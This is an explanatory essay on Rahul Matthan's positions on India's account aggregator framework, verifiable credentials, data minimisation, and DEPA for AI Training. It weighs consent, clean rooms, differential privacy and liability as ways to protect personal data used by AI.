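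Matthan replied to Jain that competition would turn a seller's market into a buyer's market, in which the customer could always negotiate. Competition has increased, with 1,076 data users connected by June 2026, but a large number of lenders does not show that any of them offers less demanding terms. Competition also helps most where lenders are pursuing the customer. Someone whom three lenders have rejected is in a weak position to negotiate with a fourth over how many months of statements to send. Jain wanted rules on which data a lender could request for each purpose. Sahamati's Fair Use standards partly meet that demand, though an industry body administers them.

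IT for Change also objected to this kind of self-regulation. Mahindru and Mittal thought consent managers handled data too sensitive for a "soft touch" approach and needed an independent regulator. On 5 June 2026, the Reserve Bank of India's *Recognition of Self-Regulatory Organisation for the Account Aggregator Ecosystem* (2026) nevertheless gave Sahamati the formal role. The Reserve Bank still licenses and supervises the aggregators, so Sahamati adds to its oversight rather than replacing it. Sahamati also promotes adoption, and its two roles will conflict whenever a safeguard would reduce the number of consents.

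Mahindru and Mittal noted that more than 400 million Indians had no internet access, about twice the number without a bank account. They feared that lenders would come to treat a lack of data as a sign that someone could not repay. But at the institutions Sahamati studied, 18.2% of the loans made through the system in the year to March 2026 went to people who had never borrowed formally before. Women received 19.8% of the loans, but without the same figures for ordinary lending, it is unclear whether account aggregators narrowed the gender gap or reproduced it.

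Both 2021 papers also criticized India for launching the system without a data protection law. Parliament has since passed the DPDP Act, but most of its rules are not yet in force.

Kapoor's 2023 assessment is much more favourable and rates the framework highly on privacy by design. Kapoor thanks Matthan for his input, so the assessment is not fully independent of the system's advocates. Kapoor and the critics disagree less than they seem to. An aggregator that cannot read the data it carries is a real design achievement, and Jain also welcomed the specific requests and the auditable record. Her complaints, like those of Mahindru and Mittal, are largely about the lender, which has more bargaining power than the customer before the transfer and receives a readable copy of the data.

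### Letting people carry their own records

By May 2025 Matthan was promoting a different design. In an Ex Machina column that month, he argues that linking institutions' systems is hard at scale because organisations of different sizes and abilities must adapt their software to a common standard, which takes months and sometimes years. India managed it in finance, but he expects it to be much harder elsewhere.

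Matthan proposes verifiable credentials instead, drawing on a paper by the organisation FIDE. These are digitally signed records that people keep themselves. Asha's bank would issue her statements in this form, and she could show them to anyone. The recipient could check the signature without contacting the bank, as airports and border officials did with Covid vaccination certificates. Matthan compares this to when patients carried their own medical files from one doctor to the next. He says credentials would make data portable "at a fraction of the cost", but gives no figures, and adds that they would need support from legislators and regulators.

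Matthan compares the two designs on cost, scale and custody. The entries below on revocation and use limitation are inferences from how each design works.

| | Account aggregator | Verifiable credential |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | The bank keeps the records and sends a copy to the lender | Asha keeps a signed copy and decides whom to show |
| Revocation | She can stop further retrievals, and the aggregator lists her consents | She can stop showing it, but may have no central list of who has a copy |
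| Use limitation | The lender promises to keep to the stated purpose | The recipient makes no promise unless a law or a separate agreement requires one |

Credentials give Asha more say over each disclosure. A lender that wanted to check her account every month would have to ask her every month, whereas one recurring consent through an aggregator lets it fetch the data without asking again. She could also use credentials with a landlord, but the landlord could then demand six months of bank statements as a condition of the lease, which no landlord can do through an aggregator.

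Neither design lets a person take back a copy that someone else already has. In November 2024, Matthan regarded the lack of use limitation as the important gap in the account aggregator system and wanted to close it by keeping raw data from the lender. In a column six months later, he recommended a design that normally gives the lender a readable copy, and he did not mention use limitation.

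## What does Matthan's approach offer for data used in AI?

AI systems use personal data both to train models and to run them. Someone first trains a model on the records of many earlier borrowers. A lender can then run the model on Asha's bank statements to decide whether she gets a loan, a step called inference. Consent to a single named transfer works fairly well for inference but badly for training.

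| | Inference: deciding on Asha's loan | Training: building the credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Records needed | One person's statements | Thousands or millions of people's loan histories |
| What the person gets | A decision she asked for | Usually nothing directly |
| Effect of refusing | She may lose the loan | Small if one person refuses, large if a whole group does |
| Effect of withdrawing later | No further retrievals | None on a model that already exists |

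iSPIRT distinguishes the two uses in the same way in *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy* and related posts. Its best evidence is a Canadian stroke registry that needed each patient's consent in 2004. Of the patients who consented, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who did not. If half the patients had consented, the true death rate would have been 14.3%, but a model trained on the registry would have learned 6.9%. Presumably many of the sickest patients were in no state to answer. That makes the example a better argument for an exception in emergency medicine than in banking, where customers can at least reply.

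Withdrawal is a more general problem. iSPIRT points out that training spreads one record's influence across billions of a model's parameters, and that nobody can reliably remove that influence without retraining the model.

### Matthan's case against collecting less data

In his column "Big Data Protection", published in Mint on 21 May 2025 as *Our data privacy safeguards could also go against us* (2025), Matthan traces privacy law to the 1973 American report. He argues that limiting data was reasonable when few organisations could afford to process much of it, but that the same limits now block useful AI.

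Organisations must state a purpose when they collect data, but they cannot foresee what AI will later make possible. Matthan imagines a system that estimates someone's risk of a disease from years of fitness tracker records. Another might use unconventional data to show that a person with no credit history would repay a loan. Both would probably require fresh consent. Hospitals that delete records after their immediate use destroy the long histories that medical AI needs as a baseline. Data minimisation also leaves developers with less data for training.

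The hospital example is the strongest of the three, because asking for consent cannot bring back records that a hospital has deleted. Fresh consent is not much of an obstacle in the other two, since each involves a person who wants something and can be asked, and account aggregators exist to collect that kind of consent.

In "Engineering for Outcomes", published in Mint on 10 December 2025 as *Artificial data scarcity* (2025), Matthan says that companies already get around data minimisation and retention limits by asking for very broad consent. The limits therefore fail to protect people, yet still threaten to deprive AI of data. He criticises the DPDP Act for telling organisations how to process data. He argues that the law should instead hold them accountable for the harm they cause, and that their algorithms should be assessed in real time to catch harm early.

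This revives his 2017 proposal but replaces periodic audits with continuous monitoring. The change would reveal harm sooner, though Matthan does not say who would do the monitoring or what they would measure. His point about evasion also applies to his own proposal. If regulators cannot make companies delete old files, they seem unlikely to do better at monitoring every algorithm those companies run.

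European regulators are still applying the older principles to AI. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board adopted a consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. It recommends that developers define precisely what they will collect, filter out some kinds of data and consider synthetic data first. In some cases, applying these principles may reduce accuracy only slightly. Mondaq's *From principles to practice* describes an Indian handbook for AI developers, whose case studies include health teams that accepted slightly less accurate models to protect privacy. A few case studies cannot show how much data medical AI needs in general, and Matthan's columns give no figures for the lost accuracy.

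### Can these columns be reconciled with DEPA?

In 2022, Matthan and Ramann counted the consent artefact's minimisation and retention limits among DEPA's strengths. Matthan still praised the account aggregator system for building in such limits in November 2024, but six months later he called the same principles unfit for the age of AI. Neither of the 2025 columns mentions DEPA or reconciles the two positions, so the possibilities below are inferences.

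The consent artefact limits only the recipient's copy. Asha's bank keeps its own records however briefly the lender holds them, and a hospital could likewise keep lifelong histories while sending out small extracts. This would preserve the data, but it would not help a developer who needs a million full histories.

Matthan might also accept limits that a person sets for one transfer but reject limits that a statute sets for everyone. That would fit his view that DEPA is about portability, but it would fit less well with the 2022 chapter, which praised DEPA for putting the principles of privacy law into practice.

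Or he may have changed his mind, as he has before. In *Do not let mind-reading AI violate our cognitive liberty* (2025), he recalls that he once thought notice and consent would be enough, a view he had abandoned by 2017.

In the May column, Matthan suggests how to use more data without exposing it. He recommends anonymisation and data trusts, institutions that manage data on behalf of a group. He also recommends federated learning, in which each institution trains a model on its own data and shares only the updates, and confidential computing, which processes data inside a protected part of a computer chip. Privacy would then depend less on how much data exists and more on who can read it. The split-computation scheme he backed for bank statements follows the same logic. In a December 2024 Ex Machina column on health data, he also supported anonymising records across the population and adding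 "Secure Data Environments" for further protection.

Matthan sees risks in some uses of more data. In March 2025, he warned in Ex Machina that insurers could create a surveillance society if they took data-based pricing too far. Insurers could also receive the disease alerts that a fitness tracker sends its owner.

### How DEPA for AI Training works

iSPIRT has been promoting a design that uses several of these techniques. Researchers at Microsoft (2022) were already describing confidential clean rooms as the next evolution of DEPA four years ago. On 30 October 2026, India's IT ministry unveiled a draft handbook for the design, prepared with iSPIRT. According to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026), the framework is distinct from the account aggregator system and deals with bulk data from which providers have removed identifying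 details.

If several banks wanted to help a start-up build a credit model, the process would run roughly like this:

1. **Supply.** The banks prepare and list their datasets. A "data collaborative", an intermediary that organises such projects, may do this for them and handle payments. Hospitals and public agencies could also be providers.
2. **Contract.** The banks and the start-up sign a machine-readable contract. Makhana Mornings' *MeitY launches handbook for controlled AI training* (2026) reports that design documents from 2023 have it specify the datasets, duration, limits on use and terms of revocation. iSPIRT adds privacy safeguards and payment.
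3. **Loading.** Each bank encrypts its data and sends it to a confidential clean room, a computing environment that even its operator cannot look into. The hardware produces cryptographic proof of the code it is running, and the data stays encrypted until the required checks succeed.
4. **Training.** Software in the clean room joins the datasets and trains the model, with protections such as differential privacy.
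5. **Release.** The trained model and its logs leave the clean room, but the banks' records do not. Only the authorised start-up can decrypt the model, while auditors can use the logs to trace what happened.

The government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, said at the handbook's launch that the model travels to the data, according to Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). In iSPIRT's account, data travels too, because the banks send an encrypted copy that the start-up can compute on but cannot read.

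Differential privacy limits how much the finished model can depend on any one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in whether they include Asha's record. For every set S of possible results, a training method M must satisfy:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, including Asha can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. The privacy losses add up as training continues. By the simplest accounting, ten such steps use a "privacy budget" of 1, which means including her can make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely. Training must stop when the budget runs out. The method adds random noise, which can make the model less accurate.

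DEPA for AI Training does not appear to be in regular use yet. iSPIRT describes the code in *DEPA for Training* as work in progress and warns against using it in production. Its demonstrations include a credit model with four data providers and a brain tumour model based on MRI scans. Abrar (2026) reports in *India's DEPA Framework* that pilots in finance and healthcare are planned.

A related system for inference is further along. In iSPIRT's Private Inferencing, one institution runs its model inside a clean room on data supplied by another. The clean room releases only an answer in a fixed format, which goes to the institution that supplied the data. The first deployment lets a financial technology company check whether its customer already has an account at a particular bank. iSPIRT reports more than two million answers in two weeks, 99% of them in under a tenth of a second. That is far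 faster than the split-computation scheme, though a yes-or-no lookup is a much easier task. But clean rooms require people to trust the chip and its maker. Cakurdova and Attoresi, in *Confidential computing*, a podcast episode from the EU's data protection supervisor, ask whether the technology simply shifts the risk elsewhere.

Matthan has endorsed confidential computing and secure data environments in general, but he does not mention DEPA for AI Training in his two 2025 columns on data scarcity. The design belongs to iSPIRT and the ministry, and it differs from the version of DEPA that he helped promote. Under DEPA for AI Training, institutions sign the contract, whereas Asha directs the transfer herself when she uses an account aggregator.

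iSPIRT argues that clean rooms remove the need for consent to *share* data, because no third party receives the raw records. Its own example shows why some people may object. Three drug companies combine their clinical trial data, although the patients consented only to the company running their trial and many can no longer be contacted. Removing names does not settle the matter, since iSPIRT itself says that people can often reverse de-identification by combining datasets. In a later reply to critics of the handbook, it says that consent should remain wherever the law requires it.

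The critics also complained that the handbook neglects the people the data is about. iSPIRT answered that data collaboratives would let individuals bargain together for a share of the value. But it expects most collaboratives to be for-profit companies paid by the developers, so they may have the same conflict of interest as account aggregators that depend on lenders.

### Harms that liability and clean rooms may miss

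Compensation cannot make a patient's diagnosis secret again. Matthan's real-time monitoring might stop a leak from spreading, and the threat of damages might make companies more careful, but neither would help the first person exposed. This is the best reason to combine liability with technology that prevents exposure, as his columns together suggest.

Matthan recommends federated learning and wants to hold organisations liable, but federated learning may make it harder to determine who is liable. *You Still See Me* (2024) argues that federated learning and homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on encrypted data, can make it unclear who collected the data, so that nobody, or even the users themselves, may count as responsible. Matthan would therefore need a law that specifies who is liable for a jointly trained model. Current Indian law may not be enough. An article in Law School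 Policy Review (2026) finds that the DPDP Act's exclusion of publicly available personal data leaves harms from AI to other laws, which provide only fragmented and limited oversight.

iSPIRT's logs could help here. They would record which data went into a model and who trained it, which would make it easier to find the culprit when something goes wrong. But iSPIRT accepts that the logs cannot judge whether a model is biased and that organisations outside the system can ignore its rules.

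A trained model can also leak information about its training data. The clean room hides the banks' records from the start-up, but the start-up takes the model away. The University of Washington's *Preserving the privacy of AI training data* warns that a well-constructed attack could extract such information from a model's answers. Differential privacy is the main defence because it limits what anyone can learn about a single person.

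That protection can make discrimination worse. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Using prototypes for private machine learning* explains that the software limits how much each record can change the model, then adds noise. Records from under-represented groups often have a larger effect because the model makes larger errors on them. If a typical record would change the model by 1 unit, a record from a small caste group would change it by 4, and the limit is 1, the typical record keeps its full influence while the other loses three quarters. A bank could protect every borrower's privacy this way and end up with a model that is less accurate for the applicants Matthan worried about in 2017.

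Asha's control over her own data also doesn't protect her from a model built on other people's data. If borrowers with her surname or postcode have often defaulted, the lender's model can give her a lower score even though she never contributed a record. Differential privacy allows this because it is designed to hide individuals while preserving patterns across groups.

Matthan's liability model handles this case better than consent does. Under it, Asha could complain of discrimination regardless of what she had signed or whose data the lender had used. Someone would still have to discover the pattern, and an auditor would need caste data to do that, which strict data minimisation would make harder to get. This supports Matthan's position, though he doesn't make the argument in either of his columns.
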